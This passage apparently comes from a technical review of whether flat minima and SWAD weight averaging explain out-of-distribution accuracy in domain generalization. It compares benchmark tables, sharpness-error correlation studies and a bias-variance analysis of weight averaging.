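The flatness measure is not adaptive, so a difference in the scale of the weights could in principle produce the same result. Scale probably had little effect here, because all the networks started from the same ImageNet weights and trained briefly at a low learning rate. A bigger limitation is that flatness was measured only on PACS, so the link between SWAD's accuracy and its flatness is an assumption on the other four datasets.

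### Accuracy on the five datasets

All the figures below are percentages of correct answers on held-out domains, for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Dataset | ERM, DomainBed | ERM, rerun by Cha and colleagues | SWAD | Gain over the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.2 | 88.1 | 3.9 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 1.8 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 3.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.8 | 50.0 | 2.2 |
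| DomainNet | 40.9 | 44.0 | 46.5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 2.7 |

SWAD raised average accuracy from 63.3% to 66.9%, a gain of 3.6 points over the ERM results of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. But Cha and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet instead of the usual 5,000, and their own ERM runs averaged 64.2%. Comparing SWAD with those runs is fairer and gives a gain of 2.7 points. DomainNet accounts for most of the difference between the two ERM averages. ERM improved by 3.1 points there with longer training, more than half of SWAD's apparent gain of 5.6.

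A gain of 2.7 points is still large for this benchmark. CORAL, one of the strongest earlier methods, matches the statistics of a network's features across training domains. It averaged 64.5%, barely above the rerun of ERM. Adding SWAD to CORAL raised the average to 67.3%, so SWAD helped about as much with a different training objective.

The gain varies a lot between target domains. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports that SWAD beat DomainBed's ERM by 4.6 points on art, 3.2 on sketches and 2.6 on cartoons, but by only 0.1 on photos, where ERM already reached 97.2%. In VLCS, SWAD gained 4.6 points on one photo collection and lost 1.0 on another.

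Larger shifts don't go with larger gains in the table, although you might expect them to if flatness matters more under larger shifts, as Cha and colleagues conjectured. Of the four datasets for which Ye and colleagues estimated diversity shift, TerraIncognita has the largest shift and the smallest gain, while OfficeHome has the smallest shift and the second-largest gain. Four datasets are too few to refute the conjecture, especially as they also differ in size and difficulty. The estimated correlation shift is close to zero on all four, so these results offer little evidence about whether flatness helps when the relationship between inputs and labels changes.

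### Is it just better training?

SWAD's results could come from better learning in general, with no special benefit under shift. Cha and colleagues tested this on PACS by comparing SWAD with methods that improve accuracy on ordinary test data, including CutMix and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Method | Accuracy on the training domains | Accuracy on the held-out domain |
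|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.6 | 85.3 |
| Mixup | 97.3 | 84.8 |
| CutMix | 97.6 | 83.8 |
| SAM | 97.4 | 85.5 |
| SWA | 97.1 | 85.9 |
| SWAD | 97.7 | 87.1 |

Like CutMix, Mixup improves accuracy on the training domains but lowers it on the held-out one. SWAD scores 3.3 points higher than CutMix on the held-out domain, although the two are almost level on the training domains. Better in-distribution accuracy therefore can't fully explain SWAD's result.

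It is less clear that SWAD helps more under shift than without it. Its gain over ERM is larger in percentage points on the held-out domain (1.8, against 1.1 on the training domains), but it removes a smaller share of ERM's errors there (about 12%, against 32%). The 1.8-point gain is also less than half the 3.9 points in the main PACS results, which suggests how much these comparisons depend on the particular runs.

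SWAD's two changes to SWA, dense averaging and a chosen averaging window, together added 1.2 points on the held-out domain. Cha and colleagues found that the full method worked better than versions without parts such as the dense averaging or the search for the window's start and end.

*Ensemble of Averages* (Arpit, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested a simpler method that averages all the weights from early in training onward instead of choosing a window. It came within 0.4 points of SWAD across the five datasets, without SWAD's three extra settings. Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging weights from many steps, with a little more from the rule for choosing those steps.

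Cha and colleagues also trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. SWAD did better than ERM and plain SWA on both. These tests extend the result beyond DomainBed to artificially corrupted images and a much larger training set.

### What a comparison of methods can show

These experiments give partial support, mainly to the intervention claim. They show that SWAD improves accuracy under several shifts and gives flatter solutions on PACS, but not that the flatness caused the improvement. SAM also gave flatter solutions than ERM on PACS, yet its accuracy on the held-out domain was only 0.2 points higher. Either SAM didn't flatten the surface enough, or averaging also helps for other reasons.

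The ranking claim concerns many individual models, but Cha and colleagues compared only four methods. The flattest was the most accurate and the sharpest the least. A random ordering would produce this pattern one time in twelve. SWA and SWAD are also so similar that they hardly count as separate cases.

A difference between methods can also hide the opposite pattern within each method. For example, ten SWAD runs could all be flatter and more accurate than ten ERM runs, even if the flatter runs within each method were always less accurate. The flatter network would then be more accurate in all 100 pairs that mix the two methods and less accurate in all 90 pairs within a method, so τ = (100 − 90)/190 = 0.05. Comparing method averages would still make flatness look like an excellent predictor, but choosing the flattest of the ten ERM networks would mean choosing the least accurate one. Cha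 and colleagues did not test whether real networks behave like this.

### SWAD in later comparisons

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 still include SWAD, usually with its original ResNet-50 results. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, for example, gives it 70.6% on OfficeHome, the same as in 2021. The ERM results have changed more. In *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026), a new run of ERM reached 67.1% on OfficeHome and 49.0% on TerraIncognita. SWAD leads this run by 3.5 points on OfficeHome and by 1.0 point on TerraIncognita, where its lead was 2.2 points over the rerun by Cha and colleagues and 3.9 over DomainBed's figure. The new ERM run did better than SWAD on two of TerraIncognita's four camera locations.

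More careful tuning can raise ERM's accuracy further. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) trained for longer, started from better ImageNet weights, used the validation images for training in a second pass, and averaged the weights throughout training. With a ResNet-50 it averaged 68.9%, two points above SWAD. Weight averaging contributed the most, and removing it lowered the average by 3.0 points. The retuned ERM without weight averaging still reached 65.9%, so other improvements to training can recover much of SWAD's original gain.

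Adding SWAD to a version of ERM++ that kept the validation images separate, as SWAD requires, raised average accuracy only from 67.7% to 68.0%. DomainNet improved by 3.9 points, but TerraIncognita and VLCS fell by 1.3 and 1.0 points. Like the result of Arpit and colleagues, this suggests that SWAD's window adds little to a simpler average. It isn't evidence against averaging itself, since ERM++ already averages weights.

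Published results for stronger pretrained networks can be misleading. Many recent studies use the ViT-B/16 vision transformer from CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) lists an average of 68.9% for SWAD with a ViT-B/16, below the 72.2% it lists for plain ERM. *PatchGen* (Tan, Yu and Yang, 2026) lists the same SWAD result as that paper on each of the five datasets, and these results are the lowest in its CLIP group.

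These figures don't show that SWAD hurts a CLIP network, because results for plain ERM vary far more between papers than the methods usually differ. Nominally the same method, ERM with a ViT-B network, averages 61.1% in *ERM++* but 75.5% in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (Ballas and Diou, 2026), which leaves SWAD out. SWAD's 68.9% is well above the first figure and well below the second, so only comparisons within a single set of experiments mean much.

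Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) make such a comparison in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* They fine-tuned an open version of CLIP with each method, using its recommended settings, and tested all the resulting networks on the five datasets. In the table, "zero-shot" means CLIP before any fine-tuning, which classifies an image by comparing it with the class names.

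| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 65.5 |
| Zero-shot | 71.5 |
| SWAD | 72.2 |
| Averaging without a chosen window | 73.6 |
| MIRO | 75.0 |
| MIRO with SWAD | 77.0 |
| MIRO with averaging, no chosen window | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 |

SWAD's gain over ERM is 6.7 points here, more than twice its gain with a ResNet-50. But the methods designed to preserve what CLIP has learned did better. MIRO keeps the network's internal features close to the pretrained ones, and CLIPood does something similar for the weights and the outputs.

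The simpler average also beat SWAD by 1.4 points, whereas Arpit and colleagues had found a small difference in SWAD's favor. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to SWAD's averaging window, because choosing the window on the training domains may favor weights that overfit to those domains. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

The zero-shot result makes the gain over ERM look less impressive. Before fine-tuning, the CLIP network did better than SWAD on every dataset except TerraIncognita, where it scored 33.2% and SWAD scored 49.0%. On the other four, SWAD beat ERM by losing less of the accuracy CLIP already had. That advantage may have more to do with pretraining than with the shape of the minimum.

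Researchers also add SWAD to newer methods as an option. Tan and colleagues tested it on networks pretrained without captions. They trained only the classifier and the normalization layers, and compared each method with and without SWAD. DINOv2 and MAE are methods for pretraining on unlabeled images, and GMDG is an earlier domain generalization method.

| Pretrained network | Method | Without SWAD | With SWAD |
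|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-B/16 | Baseline | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| MAE, ViT-B/16 | PatchGen | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | Baseline | 76.0 | 77.4 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | PatchGen | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | Baseline | 76.5 | 78.7 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | GMDG | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | PatchGen | 79.2 | 80.9 |

SWAD improved the average in all seven cases, by between 0.8 and 2.3 points. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the individual differences are uncertain, but seven gains out of seven are unlikely to be due to chance. The baseline for the largest network is less trustworthy than the others because its results on all five datasets are identical to those for training the classifier alone, which looks like a copying error. TerraIncognita was again an exception with the MAE network, where adding SWAD lowered the baseline from 25.0% to 24.5% and PatchGen from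 32.0% to 27.3%.

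## Sharpness and OOD accuracy measured across many models

The SWAD experiments compared only a few training methods, but the ranking claim needs to be tested across many models. Many such studies use in-distribution data, and sharpness does moderately well in them. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) reports that in Jiang and colleagues' study of more than 10,000 models, two measures combining sharpness with weight size scored 0.360 and 0.398 on a version of Kendall's tau. Newer measures seem to do better. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) reports that its measure tracked the generalization gap more closely than older ones across 1,152 models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and *Rényi Sharpness* reports a similar advantage for its own measure.

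Results on shifted data are much less favorable. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two hypotheses on six pools of models and concluded that none of the pools supported either one. Their strong hypothesis is the ranking claim, and their weak hypothesis is the sufficiency claim, that the flattest models do well.

### The choice of measure

Their main measure is a worst-case adaptive sharpness that limits each weight separately:

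max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with |δ_i| ≤ ρ|w_i| for every weight i.

At ρ = 0.002, their usual setting for ImageNet models, a weight of 0.5 can move by 0.001 in either direction. All the weights can move at once, so the loss can still rise considerably. They chose this measure because earlier results, including those of Kwon and colleagues, made it one of the most promising, and the failure of a measure that nobody expected to work would prove little.

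To find the worst perturbation, they took 20 steps of gradient ascent with an algorithm that sets its own step size. For the ImageNet models, they did this separately on each of eight batches of 256 training images and averaged the results. They also computed average-case sharpness, using 100 random perturbations per batch, and tried several perturbation radii for both measures.

They report every adaptive measure with and without logit normalization, which divides a classifier's scores by their standard deviation across the classes. For example, the scores (4, 1, 1) and (40, 10, 10) both become (2.83, 0.71, 0.71).

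### Models trained on ImageNet

The first pool contains 56 vision transformers that another group had trained on ImageNet from random weights. They share an architecture but differ in data augmentation, weight decay, the learning rate of a final training phase, and whether training randomly switched off units and layers. Their ImageNet errors range from 21.8% to 37.2%. The second pool contains 54 transformers that were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of images, with the same range of settings.

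The third pool contains 72 versions of a CLIP network, the original and 71 copies fine-tuned on ImageNet. The copies differ in learning rate, number of epochs, weight decay, augmentation and label smoothing (training on slightly softened labels).

The table gives τ between error and worst-case sharpness at ρ = 0.002. A positive value means flatter models tended to have lower error. The ImageNet column is in-distribution and the other four are OOD. ObjectNet contains photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

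| Pool | Logit normalization | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 trained from scratch | Yes | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| 56 trained from scratch | No | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| 54 pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Yes | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.44 |
| 54 pretrained on ImageNet-21k | No | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
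| 72 CLIP models | Yes | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| 72 CLIP models | No | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |

The CLIP models are the clearest evidence against flatness as a predictor of OOD accuracy. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in which the flatter model has the lower error is (1 + τ)/2. When sharpness is measured without normalization, that share is 60% of the 2,556 pairs on ImageNet but only 21% on ImageNet-A. Flatter models therefore tend to have slightly lower error on ImageNet, but choosing the flatter of two models would usually mean choosing the worse one on ImageNet-A.

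Chance is unlikely to explain this correlation. If sharpness and error were unrelated, τ for 72 independent models would have a standard deviation of about 0.08. A common cause is more plausible, since higher learning rates in this pool were associated with both flatter solutions and higher OOD error.

Among the transformers trained from scratch, normalized sharpness mostly separated models that had parts of the network randomly switched off during training from those that did not. These two clusters did not differ consistently in error. Within each cluster, models with stronger weight decay had fairly consistently lower error on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, but sharpness did not reflect this difference.

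Sharpness also did not reflect the benefit of pretraining on more data. When Andriushchenko and colleagues combined the first two pools, the models pretrained on ImageNet-21k had lower error but clearly higher worst-case sharpness. Their normalized average-case sharpness was about the same or higher.

This analysis used test error, but most theory concerns the gap between training and test error. When Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the analysis with that gap for the models trained from scratch and the CLIP models, the correlations changed only slightly.

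### BERT models that differ only in their seed

Training settings can affect sharpness and error separately, which makes correlations across the ImageNet pools hard to interpret. The BERT pool mostly avoids this problem because it contains 50 of the BERT copies that differ only in random seed, which sets the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

The three parts of HANS differ in how the second sentence reuses the first. The second sentence can use the same words in any order (lexical overlap), repeat an unbroken run of words (subsequence), or repeat a complete grammatical unit (constituent). The table gives τ with error for worst-case sharpness at the smallest radius and average-case sharpness at the middle radius.

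| Measure | Logit normalization | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Yes | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.21 |
| Worst-case | No | 0.04 | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| Average-case | Yes | −0.37 | −0.48 | −0.28 | 0.24 |
| Average-case | No | −0.34 | −0.58 | −0.39 | 0.16 |

For 50 unrelated pairs of values, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so most of the worst-case results are compatible with no relationship. This is already a failure, because the models' errors vary widely on the lexical overlap part.

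The average-case results are worse for flatness than Andriushchenko and colleagues' summary suggests. They describe the negative correlations as weak, but one of them, −0.58, is among the strongest correlations in the study. With that correlation, the flatter model had the higher error on lexical overlap in 79% of pairs. Because −0.58 is the most extreme of the 36 HANS correlations they list, it probably overstates the relationship somewhat.

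The same measure has a positive τ on the constituent part. Sharpness computed on the training data ranks the models the same way whatever the test set. If different models do well on different parts of HANS, no single ranking can predict accuracy on all of them.

### A controlled test on CIFAR-10

Andriushchenko and colleagues considered three possible reasons for these failures. Earlier positive results came from convolutional networks and small datasets, while the new pools contain transformers and were mostly trained on much larger datasets. The ImageNet models also stopped training well short of zero training error, and at such points worst-case sharpness mostly measures the slope of the loss instead of its curvature.

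To check, they trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes of small images. They varied the learning rate, whether they used augmentation and Mixup, and the radius of SAM, including runs without SAM. They kept only networks with at most 1% training error, which removed more transformers than ResNets. They tested OOD accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C.

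The main measure gave these values of τ at its smallest radius:

| Networks | Logit normalization | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-18 | No | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Vision transformer | Yes | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Vision transformer | No | −0.68 | −0.63 |

So the failure isn't limited to transformers, large datasets or unfinished training. For the ResNets, the sign of τ also depends on the radius. Without normalization, τ on CIFAR-10-C rises from −0.42 at a radius of 0.001 to 0.24 at 0.008.

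Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and Mixup settings, flatter ones had clearly lower error on ordinary test images. The relationship disappeared when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared networks with different settings. To see how this can happen, suppose three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and errors of 5%, 6% and 7%. Three others, trained with augmentation, have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and errors of 2%, 3% and 4%. The flatter network has lower error in all six pairs within a group but higher error in all nine pairs that mix the groups, so τ = (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

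The pattern within groups was less clear on corrupted images. The transformers did not show it consistently even on ordinary images, except in some groups trained with augmentation.

They also varied the details of the measurement. Taking up to 200 ascent steps instead of 20 made no visible difference, and batches of 16 to 128 images gave nearly the same trend. Measuring average-case sharpness on augmented training images gave similar results at small radii, but at the largest radius the correlation for the ResNets was even more negative, at −0.74 on ordinary test data.

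### Results for all the measures

One possible objection is that Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the wrong measure or radius. Their appendix lists τ for every combination they tried, with 12 definitions of sharpness on CIFAR-10 and four on the other datasets. The next table summarizes the correlations with OOD error, excluding ImageNet-V2, a newer test set from nearly the same distribution as ImageNet.

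| Pool | Correlations with OOD error | Positive | Lowest τ | Highest τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, from scratch | 48 | 22 | −0.60 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet-21k pretraining | 48 | 3 | −0.53 | 0.11 |
| CLIP | 48 | 4 | −0.67 | 0.26 |
| BERT | 36 | 6 | −0.58 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48 | 24 | −0.62 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 48 | 1 | −0.63 | 0.08 |

Only 60 of the 276 correlations are positive, and none is above 0.43. The correlations are not independent, because the measures overlap and each pool uses the same models throughout. But a reliable predictor should still have stood out.

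The best candidate is average-case sharpness with logit normalization. For the ImageNet transformers trained from scratch, its τ with OOD error is positive on every test set and at every radius, ranging from 0.29 to 0.43. In-distribution, τ ranges from 0.42 to 0.46. However, in the second pool, which has the same architecture and the same range of settings, τ with OOD error is negative, ranging from −0.06 to −0.25.

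Even in the first pool, normalizing the scores can reverse the conclusion. On ObjectNet at the smallest radius, τ across the same 56 models is 0.39 with normalization and −0.60 without it. There is no general rule for choosing which version to trust before the OOD results are known.

Adaptive sharpness removes a real defect in ordinary sharpness, but it was not a better predictor on CIFAR-10 either. For the ResNets, all 16 correlations between ordinary sharpness and error on corrupted images are positive, although none exceeds 0.24. Of the 32 correlations for adaptive sharpness, only eight are positive.

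The weak hypothesis had slightly more support than the strong one. In the first ImageNet pool, models with low normalized average-case sharpness had low error on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but some of them had high error on the OOD test sets. By a few measures, the flattest ResNets on CIFAR-10 were also the best, but other networks that were nearly as flat did much worse. The flattest transformer on CIFAR-10 was never the best.

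### About 12,000 models on DomainBed

Andriushchenko and colleagues did not use the domain generalization datasets that provided most of the evidence for SWAD. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) trained about 12,000 networks with plain ERM on three domain generalization datasets. Roughly half of the networks were trained on RotatedMNIST, which consists of handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, and the rest on VLCS or PACS. For every choice of training domains, Vedantam and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of learning rate and batch size, plus dropout and weight decay for VLCS and PACS.

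They computed about 40 measures for each network and used Spearman's correlation to compare them with error on the held-out domain. Like Kendall's tau, Spearman's correlation compares ranks and runs from −1 to 1, but its values are usually somewhat larger. Their sharpness measure is similar to adaptive sharpness, though Andriushchenko and colleagues note that it does not fully solve the rescaling problem.

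*An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* ranks sharpness 16th of 39 measures in the full ranking in its supplement, with a correlation of 0.117 with target error. Vedantam and colleagues flipped the sign of any measure whose overall correlation was negative, so 0.117 gives the size of the relationship but not whether flatter models did better or worse.

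The table compares sharpness with some of the better measures. The last column gives the correlation after combining each measure with source error (the error on held-out data from the training domains) in a single formula for all datasets.

| Measure | Target data needed | Alone | Combined with source error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy on the target | Unlabeled | 0.734 | 0.777 |
| Source error | None | 0.712 | – |
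| Predictive entropy on the source | None | 0.598 | 0.712 |
| Fisher Align | Unlabeled | 0.441 | 0.092 |
| Jacobian norm | Unlabeled | 0.420 | 0.762 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Unlabeled | 0.283 | 0.560 |
| Sharpness | None | 0.117 | 0.710 |

Adding sharpness to source error (the error on the training domains) changed the correlation from 0.712 to 0.710, so sharpness contributed nothing beyond what ordinary validation already provides. Allowing a separate formula for each dataset and set of domains raised the correlation only to 0.713. Without target data, the best of these predictors was source error alone.

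Predictive entropy measures how uncertain a network's predictions are, and is low when the network puts nearly all its probability on one class. On the target domain, it predicted error slightly better than source error did, but this advantage came from RotatedMNIST, where its correlation was 0.853 and source error's was 0.744. Source error was the better predictor on VLCS and PACS.

Maximum mean discrepancy measures how far apart the source and target images lie in the network's learned features. Adding it to source error improved predictions of target error only when Vedantam and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each set of domains, which raised the correlation to 0.829. Fitting such a formula requires the target errors of other models, so the method is impractical for judging a model in advance.

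The Fisher result is especially relevant to the argument for flatness because Fisher information measures how strongly a network's outputs respond to small changes in the weights, and so is closely related to sharpness. Fisher Align finds the most sensitive directions in weight space for source images and for target images, then scores how well the two sets match. Its correlation was 0.441, compared with 0.117 for sharpness.

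This fits the displacement picture, in which a shift's harm depends on both its direction and the curvature. But finding the relevant directions required images from the target domain. Fisher Align was also inconsistent across datasets, with correlations of 0.585 on RotatedMNIST, 0.368 on VLCS and 0.212 on PACS. Combining it with source error in one formula for all datasets gave a correlation of only 0.092, far worse than source error alone.

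Sharpness alone explained about 21% of the variance in target error, whereas an ordinary correlation of 0.117 would explain only about 1%. This discrepancy may arise because sharp models did worse in some domains and better in others. The correlations would then partly cancel when averaged, while a separate fit for each domain could use either direction. Sharpness would still be a poor guide to a new domain, because we wouldn't know which direction to expect.

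These results may not depend on ERM. Vedantam and colleagues trained another 3,000 networks on VLCS with CORAL, and most of the measures performed about the same as they had with ERM.

### Sensitivity to inputs

The Jacobian norm in the table measures how much a network's outputs change when the input changes slightly. Its correlation with target error was about 0.83 on RotatedMNIST but close to zero on VLCS and PACS. A measure that predicts target error on rotated digits may therefore not predict it on photographs and drawings.

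Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, measured sensitivity to larger and more realistic changes. They made ten altered copies of each test example, for instance by erasing patches of an image or translating a sentence into another language and back. The score for each example is the share of copies that received the most common label, so a model that gives eight of the ten copies the same label scores 0.8.

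The study tested 3,222 models on more than 100 pairs of training and test domains, including product reviews and different genres of text in MNLI. Models with higher scores tended to be more accurate on new domains, a correlation the paper describes as strong. The image tests used only digits and small pictures, so it is less clear how well the measure would work on a change of style, as in PACS. The measure also needs unlabeled examples from the new domain. Because it never perturbs the weights, its success is not direct evidence about flat minima, but stability under changes to the input may be closer to what matters under shift.

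### Flatter networks on rotated digits

Zou and colleagues report the opposite result for sharpness on RotatedMNIST, where flatter networks were more accurate on the held-out angle. They trained a small fully connected network with ERM, SWAD, Mixup and GroupDRO (which focuses on the domain with the highest loss), using six random seeds for each algorithm. They measured sharpness on the training domains and plotted it against accuracy on the held-out angle.

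Two choices make the main plot hard to interpret. It combines the four middle angles, from 15 to 60 degrees, treating them as similar tasks. If networks tested on an easier angle were also flatter, a trend would appear even if sharpness were unrelated to accuracy within each angle. Zou and colleagues also rescaled each algorithm's sharpness values before combining them, because the algorithms produce features of different sizes. The rescaling may be sensible, but it partly determines which algorithm's networks look flatter.

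They also plotted each angle separately, with 12 seeds per algorithm, and reported that sharpness and accuracy were inversely related for every algorithm. This answers part of the objection, since pooling can't create a trend within a single algorithm and angle. But with only 12 networks and no real relationship, τ would still have a standard deviation of about 0.22. A trend in one plot could easily be due to chance, so the evidence depends on the same direction appearing repeatedly.

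The shift is also mild. When the held-out angle is 30 degrees, the training data include the same kinds of digits rotated by 15 and 45 degrees. This shift is close to the small ones that Zou and colleagues' theory covers best.

### Sharpness on speech deepfakes

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a more recent positive result in *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection*. They trained systems on about 25,000 clean English recordings to tell real speech from synthetic speech. The test sets introduced other languages, new methods of faking speech, and recordings damaged by compression or transmission. Across 24 systems, they correlated sharpness with the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where false alarms and missed fakes are equally common.

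| Test set | Main change from training | τ with error |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 LA | Mostly new faking methods, similar recordings | 0.45 |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA | Compression and transmission | 0.63 |
| In-The-Wild | Uncontrolled recordings | 0.72 |
| Fake-Or-Real | Mixed public sources | 0.32 |
| WaveFake | Other fakes, some of them in Japanese | 0.36 |
| ADD 2022 | Chinese speech | 0.34 |
| SpoofCeleb | Other speakers and faking methods | 0.34 |

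Huang and colleagues treat the first set as in-domain and the other six as OOD. All six OOD correlations are positive, and two are higher than any that Andriushchenko and colleagues found under shift. But unlike Andriushchenko and colleagues, they computed sharpness on the labeled test data, so it describes the loss surface of the new domain. The claim that flat minima survive a shift is about the training loss surface.

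Sharpness on test data can be closely correlated with test error even if the shape of the training minimum has no effect on OOD error. Away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness mostly measures the slope of the loss. With the usual classification loss, the slope with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that class. The slope is 0.01 for a confident correct answer (p = 0.99) and 0.99 for a confident wrong one (p = 0.01). A model that makes many mistakes on a test set will therefore tend to have a steep loss there, and so high sharpness.

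The pool also mixes architectures, with some systems trained from scratch and others built on networks pretrained on large amounts of speech. With ordinary training, average error on In-The-Wild was 34.3% for the system trained from scratch and 6.0% for one based on a multilingual pretrained network. In a separate comparison of two systems, the pretrained one was consistently flatter. Much of the correlation could come from this difference in pretraining, in which case it would not help in choosing between two systems with the same pretraining.

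Huang and colleagues found that sharpness increased with unseen languages, new faking methods and more varied transmission, though not with more speakers. Measuring sharpness might help diagnose a failure once labeled test data exist, but those data also let one measure the error directly.

### Why the studies disagree

The designs differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| Study | Models | Differences between models | Data used for sharpness | Result under shift |
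|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Six pools, from 50 to 200 models each | Training settings, or only the seed for BERT | Training data | Mostly negative τ, highest 0.43 |
| Vedantam and colleagues | About 12,000 | Training settings | Training data | Spearman correlation of 0.117, direction not given |
| Zou and colleagues | Four algorithms, six seeds each | Algorithm and seed | Training data | Flatter networks more accurate |
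| Huang and colleagues | 24 | Architecture, pretraining and optimizer | Labeled test data | τ from 0.32 to 0.72 |

Yu and colleagues group methods for predicting a model's performance under distribution shift by whether they use labeled test data, unlabeled test data, or no test data. Training-set sharpness belongs to the last group, where prediction is hardest, so it is a little unfair to compare it with predictive entropy on the target, which uses target images. But source error doesn't need target data either, and it predicted OOD accuracy far better than sharpness did across the DomainBed models.

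Among the three studies that measured sharpness on training data, the negative results have stronger support because they come from larger pools of models and a wider range of shifts, including changes of style, image corruption and misleading word overlap. Zou and colleagues tested only rotation. The DomainBed study also included RotatedMNIST, but the learning rates of its networks varied by a factor of up to 100, while Zou and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed. Sharpness may therefore help to rank repeated runs of one training recipe but fail when the recipe changes, as it did for the CIFAR-10 ResNets on ordinary test images.

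The BERT models, which also differed only in their seeds, are evidence against this as a general rule, because the flatter ones did no better on most of HANS and often did worse. One difference between the two tests is that rotating a digit leaves its shape intact, whereas HANS penalizes a shortcut that works well on the training data. A model could be in a very flat minimum and still rely on that shortcut.

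## Does flatness explain why weight averaging works?

SWAD provides the best evidence that flatness helps under distribution shift, but averaging weights both flattens a solution and approximates an ensemble, which runs several networks on the same input and averages their predictions. Ramé and colleagues argue that this resemblance to an ensemble, rather than flatness, explains most of the gain. If so, SWAD's accuracy is weak evidence that a flat network will do well on new data.

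Weight averaging can reduce error without reaching a flatter part of the loss. For example, suppose the model is f(x) = wx, the true weight is 1, and two training runs end at 0.8 and 1.3. At x = 1, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09, while the average weight, 1.05, has an error of 0.0025. If the inputs shift to x = 3, the errors become 0.36, 0.81 and 0.0225, so averaging reduces the error by more under the shift. For either input, the loss (w − 1)²x² has the same curvature in w at all three weights. Because the model is linear in w, averaging the two predictions would give the same result as averaging the weights.

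### An average of weights as an ensemble

Real networks are approximately linear in their weights over small distances. Moving from the average weights to one of the M original sets changes the prediction by a term linear in the displacement, plus smaller second-order terms. The M displacements sum to zero, so the linear terms cancel in the ensemble's mean prediction. The averaged network's prediction therefore differs from the ensemble's only by an amount of order Δ², where Δ is the largest distance from any of the M sets to their average.

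The earlier two-weight network f(x) = u·v·x shows why the distance between the averaged weights matters. The weights (1, 1) and (1.1, 1/1.1) both compute f(x) = x, and their average computes 1.002x. The weights (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) both compute x too, but their average, (2, 2/3), computes 1.33x. An ensemble would compute x in both cases.

For squared error, Ramé and colleagues use this approximation to split the expected target error of the averaged network into four parts:

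expected error = E[bias² + (1/M)·var + ((M − 1)/M)·cov] + O(Δ²), with E taken over target examples.

If training is repeated many times, each run gives a prediction for the same target example. The bias is the gap between the correct answer and the mean of these predictions. The variance (var) measures how widely single runs scatter around that mean, and the covariance (cov) measures how far two runs deviate from it in the same direction. The last term, locality, stays small if the weights are close together.

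A single network has an expected error of bias² + variance. If the variance is 0.20 and the covariance between models is 0.05, averaging 20 models replaces the variance term with 0.20/20 + (19/20) × 0.05 = 0.0575. The next table compares this case with one where the runs are more similar, leaving out the bias and locality terms.

| Models averaged | Covariance 0.05 | Covariance 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
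| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.160 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.153 |
| 60 | 0.053 | 0.151 |

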